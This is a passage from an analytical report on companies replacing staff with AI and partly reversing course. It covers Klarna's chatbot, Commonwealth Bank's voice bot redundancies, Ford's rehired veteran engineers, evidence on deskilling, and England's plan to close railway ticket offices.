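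Klarna itself would lose money only if customers left. Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the US financial regulator, reports revenue of $30 per active customer at the end of 2024, with about $12 left after payment and lending costs. About 3.3 million of Klarna's 92 million active customers would have had to leave for a year to wipe out $40 million. A customer angry about a disputed bill can stop shopping with Klarna but still has to deal with the company until the dispute is over, so customers could bear much of the loss without it showing up in Klarna's accounts.

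Klarna's $40 million figure also leaves out the benefit to customers. If they really saved nine minutes each and valued their time at $10 an hour, they gained $1.50 a conversation, slightly more than Klarna did. On these assumptions, the hidden loss would have to reach almost $3 a conversation before Klarna and its customers together were worse off. The assistant also answered at any hour in more than 35 languages, which Siemiatkowski called a huge improvement for immigrants.

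### What changed in May 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). He said Klarna would invest in its human support and make clear to customers that "there will be always a human if you want".

Fortune's headline, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025), described a reversal, but within hours Fortune had added a Klarna spokesperson's comment that "we're very much still AI-first". Bloomberg's headline, *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025), was more accurate. The recruitment drive was a pilot with two agents, who worked remotely and chose their own hours. Klarna hoped that such agents would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it was using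 through suppliers. Klarna still did not replace employees who left, and Siemiatkowski expected the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year.

Even the promise of access to a human was not new, since he had told CBS News in 2024 that customers should keep that option. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant that year, found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person. According to Ivanova, Orosz called it a filter in front of customer support.

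Siemiatkowski's remark about quality, usually read as a verdict on the chatbot, fits the human service at least as well. March reports his complaint that outsourced agents had "limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates". Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that Klarna had laid off service staff with institutional knowledge, but by Siemiatkowski's account it had no such staff to lay off. Any knowledge lost was the suppliers', and if he was right about their agents, there was not much of it. Pugh's point about nurses who read from a screen applies here, because Klarna had made its human service more mechanical before it introduced the chatbot.

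By September he was saying that Klarna may have gone too far in using AI to cut costs at the expense of service and product improvement (Reuters, *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025). The assistant's workload still grew, by Klarna's count, from the equivalent of 800 full-time agents in May to 853 in November.

### The figures since then

Klarna's service cost per transaction fell from 32 cents in early 2023 to 19 cents in early 2025, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). The first of those two years came before the assistant, so it can't take credit for the whole fall. Total spending on customer service and operations has since risen, though more slowly than revenue:

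| Quarter | Service and operations | A year earlier | Change | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $50m | $42m | +19% | +26% |
| October–December 2025 | $51m | $46m | +10% | +38% |
| January–March 2026 | $54m | $51m | +6% | +44% |
| April–June 2026 | $58m | $51m | +14% | +27% |

The figures for 2026 come from Klarna's half-year accounts (Klarna, 2026). They include share-based pay, which the figures for the last quarter of 2025 leave out, so each row is comparable only with its own previous year. Without changes in exchange rates, the 10% rise at the end of 2025 would have been 2%.

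Klarna's service spending looks better when measured against revenue, because the company now earns more from each customer through interest and subscriptions. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, active customers grew by 8% and service spending by 14%, so the service cost per customer rose from about 46 to 48 cents a quarter. Possible causes include a weaker dollar, better human support and more questions from people who now have a Klarna card or savings account, but Klarna's accounts do not separate these effects.

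Klarna said in November 2025 that the assistant had saved $60 million. It measures the saving against what it would otherwise have spent, so its costs could have risen even if the claim is true. Outsiders can't check the estimate of what it would have spent. It is unclear whether the $60 million covers a year or the whole period since launch. If it covers the whole period, the annual rate is a little below the original $40 million.

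Customers do not appear to have left in large numbers. PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026) reports that Klarna had 122 million active customers in the third quarter of 2026, up from the 114 million that Customer Experience Dive reported a year earlier. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reports that revenue grew by 12% and the net loss shrank. But Klarna has also been signing up shops quickly, and the new shoppers they bring can offset the loss of annoyed ones in the total.

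### Hard cases inside a good average

Klarna said in 2025 that satisfaction had not dropped after the assistant arrived, in the same month that Siemiatkowski spoke of lower quality. Both statements can be true if the average conceals two kinds of customer. Here is an invented example in which 80 of every 100 conversations are simple and 20 are complex:

| Who answers | Satisfied, simple cases | Satisfied, complex cases | Satisfied overall |
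|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| Machine | 85% | 50% | 78% |

The machine is "on a par", yet people with a complex problem are much worse off. Siemiatkowski later described the same pattern, telling March's publication that AI often handled basic tasks, such as checking a payment's status, more efficiently than people, but that satisfaction with complex problems tended to be higher with a skilled agent. Leggett said that customers had complained of generic answers to complicated questions.

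The real comparison may have been even less like-for-like. If the assistant kept the simple chats and passed the rest to human agents, its score came mostly from easy cases and theirs from hard ones. Equal scores would then hide the assistant's weaker performance. Klarna could have dealt with this by comparing conversations of the same type, or by sending some customers to a person at random.

The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence than satisfaction scores because it depends on what customers did. But customers who give up don't write again either, so someone who pays a disputed $30 because arguing is too tiresome looks the same in the figures as someone whose problem the assistant solved.

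A better model can fix a weakness on complex cases. The assistant that Orosz tested in 2024 mostly quoted documents, whereas current models can carry out long tasks in other software, so the line between simple and complex cases has surely moved. An organisation that sorted its cases in 2024 would need to sort them again now.

### Knowing that a person is there

The promise of a human agent is worth something even to customers who never use it, because people who borrow from a company may care that a person would listen if something went wrong. Satisfaction scores don't measure this, since they come from people rating a conversation they have just had. To measure it, Klarna would have had to ask customers who hadn't contacted it, or tell some of them that a person was always available and see whether they behaved differently.

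A perfect machine would fix the weakness on complex cases, but customers would still lose the assurance that they can reach a person. Some people would be content with a flawless machine, but others would still want someone who can make an exception and answer for it. Some laws now guarantee access to a person for that reason. Klarna's customers seem to have lost little, since they could reach an agent throughout. Siemiatkowski changed how prominently Klarna promised this access, and he justified the change by the value of the brand. Klarna has published no estimate of what the promise is worth.

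### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists have a standard explanation for why quality slips when an organisation concentrates on cost. In "Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses" (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In a simple version, the pay is:

pay = fixed wage + *a* × measured result + *b* × unmeasured result

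Because nobody can measure the other result, *b* has to be zero. Suppose an agent earns $1 for each chat closed and closes one every five minutes. Spending ten extra minutes helping a worried borrower understand a repayment plan costs the agent $2. The larger *a* is, the more the agent loses by helping. If both kinds of work are equally tiring, even a small bonus for closing chats leads the agent to put all their effort into that.

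Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when the unmeasured work is essential, the employer may do best to pay no bonus, even for results it can measure perfectly. This relies on people doing a reasonable job for a flat wage, which they often do. In their well-known example, teachers paid by test scores may neglect curiosity and clear expression, which the tests miss. The other remedy is to split the job, so that one person does the measurable work for a strong bonus and another does the rest for a fixed wage.

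The model only partly fits Klarna. A chatbot earns no wage and does not tire, so it does not shift effort between tasks, but the people around it do. Engineers improve whatever score their managers watch, and managers who have to cut supplier bills will look for conversations to automate. Outsourced agents working to rigid templates resemble the worker in the model, although how Klarna's suppliers paid them is not public.

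Klarna also measured quality, which the simple version of the model rules out. By Siemiatkowski's account, the problem was the weight given to cost. The general model allows for this, because effort depends on the relative size of *a* and *b* even when both are above zero. A company can therefore track satisfaction carefully and still neglect it if it rewards people for cutting costs but not for good satisfaction scores.

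In 2025 Siemiatkowski described an arrangement in which AI handles simple questions and skilled people handle complex ones, which resembles Holmström and Milgrom's split job. It works only if Klarna does not judge the people by the measures it uses for the AI. Agents who handle only complex questions will take longer over each case and leave more of their customers unhappy, however good they are. A manager who compares their averages with the AI's will conclude that the AI is better and give it more of the complex cases too.

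## Commonwealth Bank's voice bot and the 45 jobs

Klarna's agents worked for outside suppliers, so Klarna could use fewer of them without defending its figures to them. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, tried to cut jobs among its own staff, who could challenge its reasons at a tribunal. In June 2025 the bank put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. In late July it declared 45 call-centre jobs redundant, and on 21 August it withdrew the cuts and apologised. The central question in the dispute was how many calls the bot had left for people to answer.

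### From launch to apology

The bot asks callers why they are ringing and passes them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said that automating simple queries left its staff free for complex ones that need "empathy and experience". On 29 July, the bank confirmed that it was cutting 45 jobs (Reuters, 2025). The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, counted 90 cuts in all, including some in customer messaging, which the bank's staff in India also handle.

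The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In *We’re disputing CBA’s anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*, the union complained that the bank had produced no evidence for the 2,000 figure, had refused to hand over its health and safety risk assessment and would not explain how it had chosen which jobs to cut. In August the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

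After a three-week review, the bank reversed its decision to cut the jobs. Its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", a spokesperson said in iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, and so the roles were not redundant. The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment.

The bank did not say what it had overlooked, but according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, management admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, also reports that the bank conceded calls had risen. If the union's version is right, the bank knew about the rise but wrongly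 assumed it was temporary.

### Turning calls into posts

The bank has not published the model that led from 2,000 calls to 45 posts. A rough check is possible with assumed staffing figures, none of which come from the bank. Suppose a full-time agent is paid for 38 hours a week. Leave, breaks, training and meetings take a quarter of that, and the agent spends 80% of the rest on calls and the remainder waiting for the next one. That leaves 38 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 22.8 hours of calls a week, and the number of posts follows:

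posts released = (calls saved × minutes per call ÷ 60) ÷ 22.8

| Average length of a saved call | Hours saved per week | Posts released |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 100 | 4 |
| 6 minutes | 200 | 9 |
| 10 minutes | 333 | 15 |
| 15 minutes | 500 | 22 |
| 31 minutes | 1,033 | 45 |

So 2,000 fewer calls a week would match the work of 45 posts only if each call would have taken about 31 minutes. Few calls to a bank's general enquiries line last that long, and the ones a bot can handle alone are likely to be the shortest. If agents spent every paid hour on calls, the required length would rise to 51 minutes.

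The gap could be narrower if the 45 included part-timers. If they averaged half a week each, the required call length falls to about 15 minutes. The bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on, because the specialist no longer had to find out what the caller wanted. If the team still took 40,000 calls a week, saving about 75 seconds on each, in addition to the time saved on the 2,000 six-minute calls, would free up 45 posts. But the bank based its case on the number of calls, not their length.

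This fault could largely have been fixed. A bot that handled about 10,000 six-minute calls a week would have made the 45 jobs redundant if demand had held steady, and current voice systems may well be able to do that. The dispute produced no evidence that customers missed speaking to a person. The bank's own remark about empathy implies that human contact matters in some calls, but the bank published no measure of how much.

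### Eight weeks of evidence

At most eight weeks passed between the bot's launch and the announcement of the cuts, and the bank needed some of that time for its analysis. Over so short a period, both sides' accounts of call volumes could have been true. For example, if the line received 40,000 calls a week before the launch and demand then rose by 8% to 43,200, a bot that handled 2,000 calls would leave 41,200 for staff. An analyst who reported that the bot was saving 2,000 calls a week and staff who reported taking 1,200 more than before would both be right. The saving, like Klarna's, is measured against what would have happened without the bot, but the number of staff needed depends on how many calls they actually receive.

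Ordinary variation in call numbers is also a problem. If the weekly total on that imaginary line typically strayed from its average by 2,000 calls, and the bank compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after, chance alone would produce a fall of 2,000 or more in the weekly average about 8% of the time. Six months of data on each side would make a chance fall that large very unlikely, but a longer comparison is more likely to include other changes, such as a new product or a fee refund that prompts customers to call. To separate the bot's effect from these, the bank could have sent a random tenth of callers straight to a person and compared the staff time that each group used over the following weeks. This would also have counted the staff time spent on people who gave up on the bot and rang again or went to a branch.

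The phone staff had no such experiment, but they knew that managers were asking them to work extra hours. A bank doesn't usually pay overtime when it has 45 more phone staff than it needs. The bank's rosters must have shown the extra hours too, and its vacancy list had about 220 open frontline roles in retail banking when it announced the cuts. These were not necessarily phone jobs, but some might have suited the 45 workers.

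Staff can be wrong about what a machine can do, though, and they have a stake in the answer. Kathryn, a bank worker who joined a Finance Sector Union delegation to politicians in Canberra, had worked in customer messaging before a chatbot took over the work. She said she and her colleagues "never thought the Chatbot would be able to complete the entire messaging process". People who do a job are well placed to report the current workload and how difficult the cases are, but they know much less about what next year's software will do.

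### What the employer has to explain

Australian law gave the staff a way to use what they knew. Mondaq's *The importance of getting redundancies right* explains that, under section 389 of the Fair Work Act, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job because its operations have changed. The employer must also have met any duty to consult in the industry's minimum terms or in its enterprise agreement, the binding deal on pay and conditions between a company and its staff. HopgoodGanim's *Avoiding pitfalls in redundancy*, a law firm's note on a Commission ruling, adds that an employer who skips required consultation loses its protection against unfair dismissal claims, even when consulting would have changed nothing.

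The first condition let staff challenge the bank's forecast on the facts. If calls were rising and team leaders were answering them, the bank still needed people to do the job.

The Fair Work Commission's *Fair Work (Model Terms) Determination 2025* (2025) contains the official template for the duty to consult. Companies can agree their own wording, so the bank's exact duties may have differed. Under the template, an employer that has made a "definite decision" on a major change must discuss the change, its likely effect on staff and ways to avoid or reduce the harm with the affected staff and their representatives. It must also give them the reasons for the change in writing and consider their replies promptly and genuinely, though it need not accept them. If the two sides can't settle a dispute, either can take it to the Commission, which may mediate, recommend a solution and finally impose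 one.

The template has two weaknesses as a check on a readiness test. An employer may withhold commercially sensitive information, and a bank could argue that this includes its call volumes. The duty to consult begins only after the employer has decided, when managers have already committed themselves to the saving. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Consultation and cooperation in the workplace best practice guide* (2025) describes earlier consultation, in which employers ask for employees' views and consider them "when making decisions".

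The voice bot dispute produced an admission but no data. The bank withdrew before the Commission ruled on the 45 posts, and the weekly call figures remain private. A parallel dispute over 283 other job cuts, many of them in technology, led to a review directed by the Commission. The bank had denied that it was replacing any of those posts overseas. Robbie (2025), in *‘These jobs would have disappeared without scrutiny’*, reports that the review found at least two that the bank was duplicating in India, and that the bank then took down 30 Indian job adverts with similar or identical titles. The bank replied that the two posts were for product owners, most of whose team already worked in India.

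Two posts out of 283 is a small correction, and most of those cuts went ahead. In *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues*, the Finance Sector Union also claims credit for saving 11 more posts, including that of a manager responsible for making digital services accessible. This kind of scrutiny finds cuts that the employer can't justify by its own criteria. It does little about a cut that saves money as planned but leaves customers worse off, because the legal test is whether the employer still needs the job done.

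### How many firms rehire

The 45 workers had not yet left, so the bank could undo its mistake cheaply. Other firms discover the mistake after people have left. The recruitment firm Robert Half surveyed 2,000 hiring managers in the United States and Canada. Just under a third of those who had cut a role mainly because of AI later hired for the same or a similar one, according to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026).

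TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) also gives the figure as 29%, but describes it as a share of all the companies surveyed and says they rehired for exactly the same roles. The first version is narrower and more plausible, since most firms have cut no jobs because of AI. But it rests on fewer responses, which makes the result less certain. If only 300 of the 2,000 managers had cut such a role, the 29% would be 87 people. Some of them may have hired because business grew, regardless of how well the AI worked.

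Giving their reasons, about 40% of managers said AI could not replace institutional knowledge, 38% said they had underestimated the need for human quality control, and 35% said the productivity gains had been disappointing. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so these findings suit its business. But the Information Age article also includes Robert Half's advice to keep and train existing staff, which would bring the firm less business.

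A survey by the research firm Gartner suggests that a minority of firms are at risk. Of the 321 customer service leaders it questioned in October 2025, 20% had reduced staff while moving to AI. Gartner also predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that cut service staff will have refilled the posts under other job titles. The firm sells advice to these same companies, and its forecast is not yet evidence of how often they refill posts.

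Published cases are no better guide to how often companies reverse job cuts, because companies announce cuts to shareholders and tend to reverse them quietly. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, for the Associated Press, writes that it is "hard to know" how common reversals are. Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, told her that employers overlook work beyond the job description, such as building trust within a team. These hidden tasks may explain some of the rehiring. Commonwealth Bank's omission was simpler, because the 45 were employed mainly to answer the phone.

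### Cuts and consultation in 2026

The bank still cut jobs after the reversal. It cut about 300 posts early in 2026 and about 120 more later in the year. Automation directly affected only six of the 120, according to Henderson (2026), in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push*, so headlines linking job cuts to AI may be a poor guide to what work has been automated. In February 2026 the bank also announced a training scheme worth about A$90 million over three years. According to Commonwealth Bank's *Future workforce* (2026), about 5,000 employees had moved to new roles inside the bank over the previous year, and technology's effect on jobs would be uneven and hard to predict.

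The bank cut another 176 technology and engineering posts in July, and in September the union revealed 172 more cuts, plus 232 people whom the bank would redeploy. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) gives the union's total for the year as more than 1,000. The four reported rounds come to about 770, so the union may be including redeployed staff. The bank says more than 500 of the people whose posts it cut have moved to other jobs there.

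In November a parliamentary committee summoned the heads of Australia's four largest banks to two days of hearings, with job cuts high on the agenda. Its chair, Ed Husic, said beforehand he wanted to know whether directors' insurance would cover boards that adopted AI without thinking through the consequences, as The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports.

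The same month, Commonwealth Bank's staff voted on a new enterprise agreement. The Finance Sector Union's *Commonwealth Bank Enterprise Agreement 2026* (2026) sets out what the union had asked for, including consultation before any definite decision and discussions with the whole team, so that remaining staff can say how the cuts would affect their workload. The union's summary of the deal lists a committee on AI and a provision on workforce change and retraining, but not consultation before a definite decision.

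## Ford's automated quality checks and the return of its engineers

Commonwealth Bank found its mistake before the 45 workers had left, but Ford lost much of its engineering experience and then spent three years replacing it. In late June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the company had hired or promoted about 350 veteran engineers, whom it calls "gray beards", partly because AI had not delivered the quality they expected. According to headlines, Ford had replaced its inspectors with machines and had to ask them back, but this is only partly right.

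### Cameras on the line and requirements in the design office

Ford had automated two kinds of work. The better documented is inspection on the assembly line, where Ford began working with IBM in 2020 (WardsAuto, 2026). A phone mounted beside the line photographs a part, such as an electrical connector, and a model trained on pictures of good and bad parts passes or fails it. A worker can push a loose connector into place in a second, but the repair can take hours if nobody notices the fault until the end of the line. Ford counts 150 million inspections and 400,000 flagged problems that a worker might have missed, or about one in 375. Those totals don't show how many alarms were false or how many faults the cameras missed.

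Ford has said much less about the AI it used in design. *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality* (Moore, 2026) quotes Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, as saying the company had mistakenly expected that introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements that we had" would produce a high-quality product. A design requirement is a written rule that a part must meet, such as a minimum gap between a cable and a metal edge. Ford has not named the software or the parts involved.

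Press coverage often confused design review with inspection on the production line. The BBC's report, which the Safety Critical Systems Club reposted, calls the returning staff "quality inspectors". But according to *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026), they review designs weekly, before the drawings reach a factory. Ford kept its cameras and now has more than 1,000 of them in 33 plants. For the launch of the 2026 Expedition, its Kentucky truck plant added 203 human inspectors and used six times as many AI inspection tools as the year before. Poon's admission is therefore mainly about design, since Ford was adding both people and machines on the line.

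### Who left, and why

"Rehired" also describes only some of the specialists. Ford told the car site Motor1 that it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent", according to Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. Some were former employees and others came from suppliers or rival carmakers. Ford has not said how many belong to each group.

There is also no good evidence that Ford dismissed its experts because AI could do their work. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the shortage to a restructuring in 2019, a year before the IBM partnership began. The Next Web's *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (2026) reports that Ford has also shed about 5,300 salaried posts since 2020, and that Poon was vague about why the engineers had left. He said many retired or left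 before anyone had put their knowledge into the company's AI systems.

Ford probably overlooked timing when it assessed whether the work was ready for automation. It judged that AI could work from its written requirements just as it was losing the people who knew what those requirements left out. Poon said AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it".

### What an engineer knows that the requirements do not contain

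Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but have not written down, and in some cases could not. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularised the idea, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell".

In an invented example, a bundle of wires must run at least 10 millimetres from any metal edge, and a new design passes because it leaves 12. An engineer who worked on an earlier van objects to the design because that van's plastic clips loosened after two winters and the bundle sagged onto a bracket. She also knows that workers fitting the dashboard tend to tug the wires to the left. The insulation would wear through after 40,000 miles.

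A machine that checks drawings against the requirement approves this one, because the drawing does meet the requirement. More computing power or a better reading of the rule wouldn't change the result, because the rule doesn't cover the sagging clip. If the machine also learns from past designs, its data includes the ones Ford approved but may leave out the ones that somebody talked a colleague out of. The cameras have a similar limit. They learn from pictures of faults that people have already recognised, so they may pass an unfamiliar fault.

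Carscoops reports that Ford specialist Samuel Matt and his team found during early testing that part of a manual tailgate closure for the Explorer didn't work. Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day* reports that engineers who take engines apart for inspection found a wrongly fitted clip that holds a piston in place before the fault had spread beyond a few hundred vehicles. In both cases people found the fault by handling the parts, though neither case proves that a machine would have missed it.

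Much tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been yet. The engineer in the example can say what went wrong with the van, and Ford can then raise the minimum gap to 20 millimetres. A machine might even find the pattern without her if it had the warranty claims for every van with worn wires. Ford has asked its specialists to improve the data that train its AI, on the assumption that the missing knowledge can be supplied. Rosenholtz concludes that the specialists are training their own replacements. That may be so, but they are also training junior engineers, and future cars will have faults that no past claim describes.

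### How much credit the engineers deserve

On 25 June 2026, Ford came first among mainstream brands in an annual survey of new-car quality by the research firm J.D. Power. Ford's owners reported 152 problems per 100 vehicles, four fewer than Nissan's, according to JD Power (2026). Ford's figure fell by 41 in a year, while the industry average fell by 17, from 192 to 175.

Ford (2026) credits its improvement to many changes. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, suppliers and quality under one manager, and it later replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas. It brought suppliers into design work earlier and gave plant workers AI cameras. It also credits the veteran engineers, and says there were roughly 300 of them. Since Ford beat Nissan by only four problems, any change that contributed more than a tenth of the 41-problem improvement could have decided first place.

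Ford's largest gain was in infotainment (screens, sound and phone connections), where the industry as a whole got worse. Ford attributes the gain to better software. TechSpot reports that the company had set up a 40-person software testing team and more than 100,000 automated tests that use AI. Hardware design specialists probably contributed little to the gain.

The survey also covers only the first 90 days of ownership. It counts annoyances as well as defects, and better cupholders improved the industry's score more than anything else. A wire that wears through after 40,000 miles would not appear in it. Recalls capture such faults better, and Ford's recall record is poor. In 2025 it issued nearly twice as many recalls as the previous record for a carmaker, General Motors' 77 in 2014, according to ArcaMax. By late June 2026 it had issued another 51, covering more than 11 million vehicles.

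Most recalls concern cars designed years ago, so they aren't evidence against the new specialists. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, expects recalls to fall but would not say when. Ford (2026) reports that warranty costs were lower in 2025 than in 2024. This is encouraging, but every change on the list could have helped. The weekly reviews are mandatory, so there are no vehicles without them for comparison. Ford could have learned more by introducing the reviews on some models a year before others.

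### Losing the ability to check

Ford lost knowledge because people left, but an organisation can also lose it while everyone stays, if a machine takes over the work that kept them skilled. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator then handles the hardest cases with less practice than before. New staff are even less prepared, because they never do the routine work their seniors learned from.

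The best-known evidence from modern AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. Afterwards, doctors examined some patients with the software and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared only the examinations without it, 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

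The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be small. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else that changed over the winter might explain the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that doctors may have missed more because they were busier. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months.

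The results with the software partly support this doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, about three percentage points lower than their unaided rate before it arrived. If they had lost only their unaided skill, the software should have made up for it. The drop could be chance, but we would also expect it if the doctors were rushed or the patients had changed.

Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If they had only got into the habit of waiting for the software to highlight something, they might lose that habit after a few weeks of unaided work, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. The study did not follow the doctors for long enough to distinguish between the two.

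An older experiment with pilots helps to show which abilities fade. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports how 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their manual control of the aircraft held up well, even though many seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed, which is the skill a person needs to check a machine.

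### Why the cost does not appear in a yearly business case

Suppose a carmaker saves $70 million a year by cutting 350 engineers who cost $200,000 each. The cars designed without them go on sale in the fourth year and cost an extra $300 million a year to repair. The cut looks like a success at the end of the third year, when the company is $210 million ahead, but a year later the company is $20 million behind. These figures are invented, but the delay is realistic. Ford cut jobs in 2019, and in 2023 defects cost it about $1 billion, according to Carscoops, although the pandemic and new vehicle launches also played a part.

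The loss also appears in a different budget, because the engineering department records the saving while the warranty department pays for the repairs. The warranty department can attribute a failure to several other causes, and the people best able to trace it to a missing design review have left. With fewer experts checking drawings, the company finds fewer faults at the design stage, so its internal reports may improve while its cars get worse. As in Robert Half's rehiring survey, managers may recognise the value of the experts' knowledge only after the cuts. A later case describes a bank laboratory's formula for scoring know-how beforehand.

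Sometimes the lost skill doesn't matter. Few accountants can still add long columns of figures in their heads, and nobody is worse off, because calculators are reliable, cheap and always to hand. For colonoscopy, the answer depends on how often doctors use the software:

change in detection = *s* × gain with AI − (1 − *s*) × loss without AI

Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomised trials and found detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of eight points. If the Polish fall of six points is real and applies elsewhere, a hospital has a net gain in detection once *s*, the share of examinations that use AI, exceeds 43%.

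Yuichi Mori, one of the Polish study's researchers, noted that the doctors in those trials may have lost skill by using AI, which would make their unaided results too low and the gain from AI too large. If this effect accounted for the whole six points, the true gain would be only two points, and the hospital would need to use AI in more than 75% of examinations to improve its results overall. A hospital that always uses it would still do better, except on days when the software is down.

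Expert checkers also matter less where something other than their judgement can catch the machine's mistakes. An electrical test can show whether a connector works, regardless of the camera's result. Ford now tests vehicles to the equivalent of 15 years or 225,000 miles, which might reveal the sagging wires in the example even if no engineer remembered the van. But somebody has to decide what the test includes, and it could miss the sagging wires if it doesn't simulate two cold winters.

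## The plan to close railway ticket offices in England

On 5 July 2023, 13 train companies proposed closing most of England's railway ticket offices. Passengers would buy tickets from machines, websites and apps, and the staff would move to platforms and concourses. The companies had to publish the plan before carrying it out, and passengers told them what it left out. Ford, by contrast, learned what its written requirements left out only after many of the engineers who knew had gone. By the end of October the government had told the train companies to drop the plan.

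### The case for closing

The Rail Delivery Group, the train companies' joint body, set out the argument for the closures in a press release, *Proposals to update the railway for how passengers use it today*. Ticket offices sold 82% of all tickets in the mid-1990s, when the industry wrote its rules on selling them, but 12% by 2022. The group estimated that passengers could make 99% of ticket office transactions at a machine or online, and it promised that more staff would be out in stations giving face-to-face help.

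The railway was also short of money. Revenue was 30% below its pre-pandemic level, and Simon Moorhead of the Rail Delivery Group told MPs, in the Transport Committee's *Accessible transport* (2023), that the government was paying £10 million a day in subsidy. Moorhead said the plan came from the industry, but according to Modern Railways' *Major stations could lose facilities in cull*, the Treasury and the Department for Transport had driven it. The same article gives the number of stations under review as 974.

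Counter sales really had fallen, and they had fallen further by the time of the hearing. Moorhead put the counters' share for 2023 at about 7%. Chiltern Railways sold 18% of its journeys at counters, half the share of three years earlier. Avanti West Coast's counters averaged 6% across 20 stations, and its counter at Glasgow Central in Scotland, which it also wanted to close, sold only 1%. A ticket office costs much the same to run whether it sells 50 tickets a day or 500, so the cost of selling each ticket rises as passengers switch to their phones, even if the clerk does the job as well as ever.

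### What the rules asked the companies to prove

The Ticketing and Settlement Agreement, a contract between train companies that dates from rail privatisation in the 1990s, sets the opening hours of each office. The Department for Transport's *Secretary of State for Transport's Ticketing and Settlement Agreement ticket office guidance* (2023) describes the agreement's test for a major change. The change must improve on current arrangements in "quality of service and/or cost effectiveness", and the public must keep "widespread and easy access to the purchase of rail products". Two official watchdogs, London TravelWatch in and around the capital and Transport Focus elsewhere, can object if a proposal fails either condition. The company must then withdraw the proposal or ask the Transport Secretary to decide.

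Because the first condition says "and/or", a company could, on a literal reading, meet it by saving money even if the service got worse. The other condition covers only buying tickets, so a locked waiting room would breach neither. The department's guidance is broader and lists information, lifts, waiting rooms, disabled toilets and the security that visible staff provide under quality of service. The agreement also requires a company to consider disabled passengers and "dependent users". Hidden tasks therefore counted as evidence, but the wording does not prevent a large enough saving from outweighing them. Moorhead took a narrower view and told MPs that the rules on opening hours were "not really about staff at all".

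For smaller cuts, a company does not have to consult the public, and the department looks mainly at sales. It will not normally object to shorter hours, even a cut from 14 hours a day to seven, if the office sells an average of seven tickets an hour or fewer in the period the company wants to cut. The guidance treats low sales as a sign that few passengers will suffer. An office that sells six tickets an hour would meet this test even if its clerk also answers 20 questions an hour.

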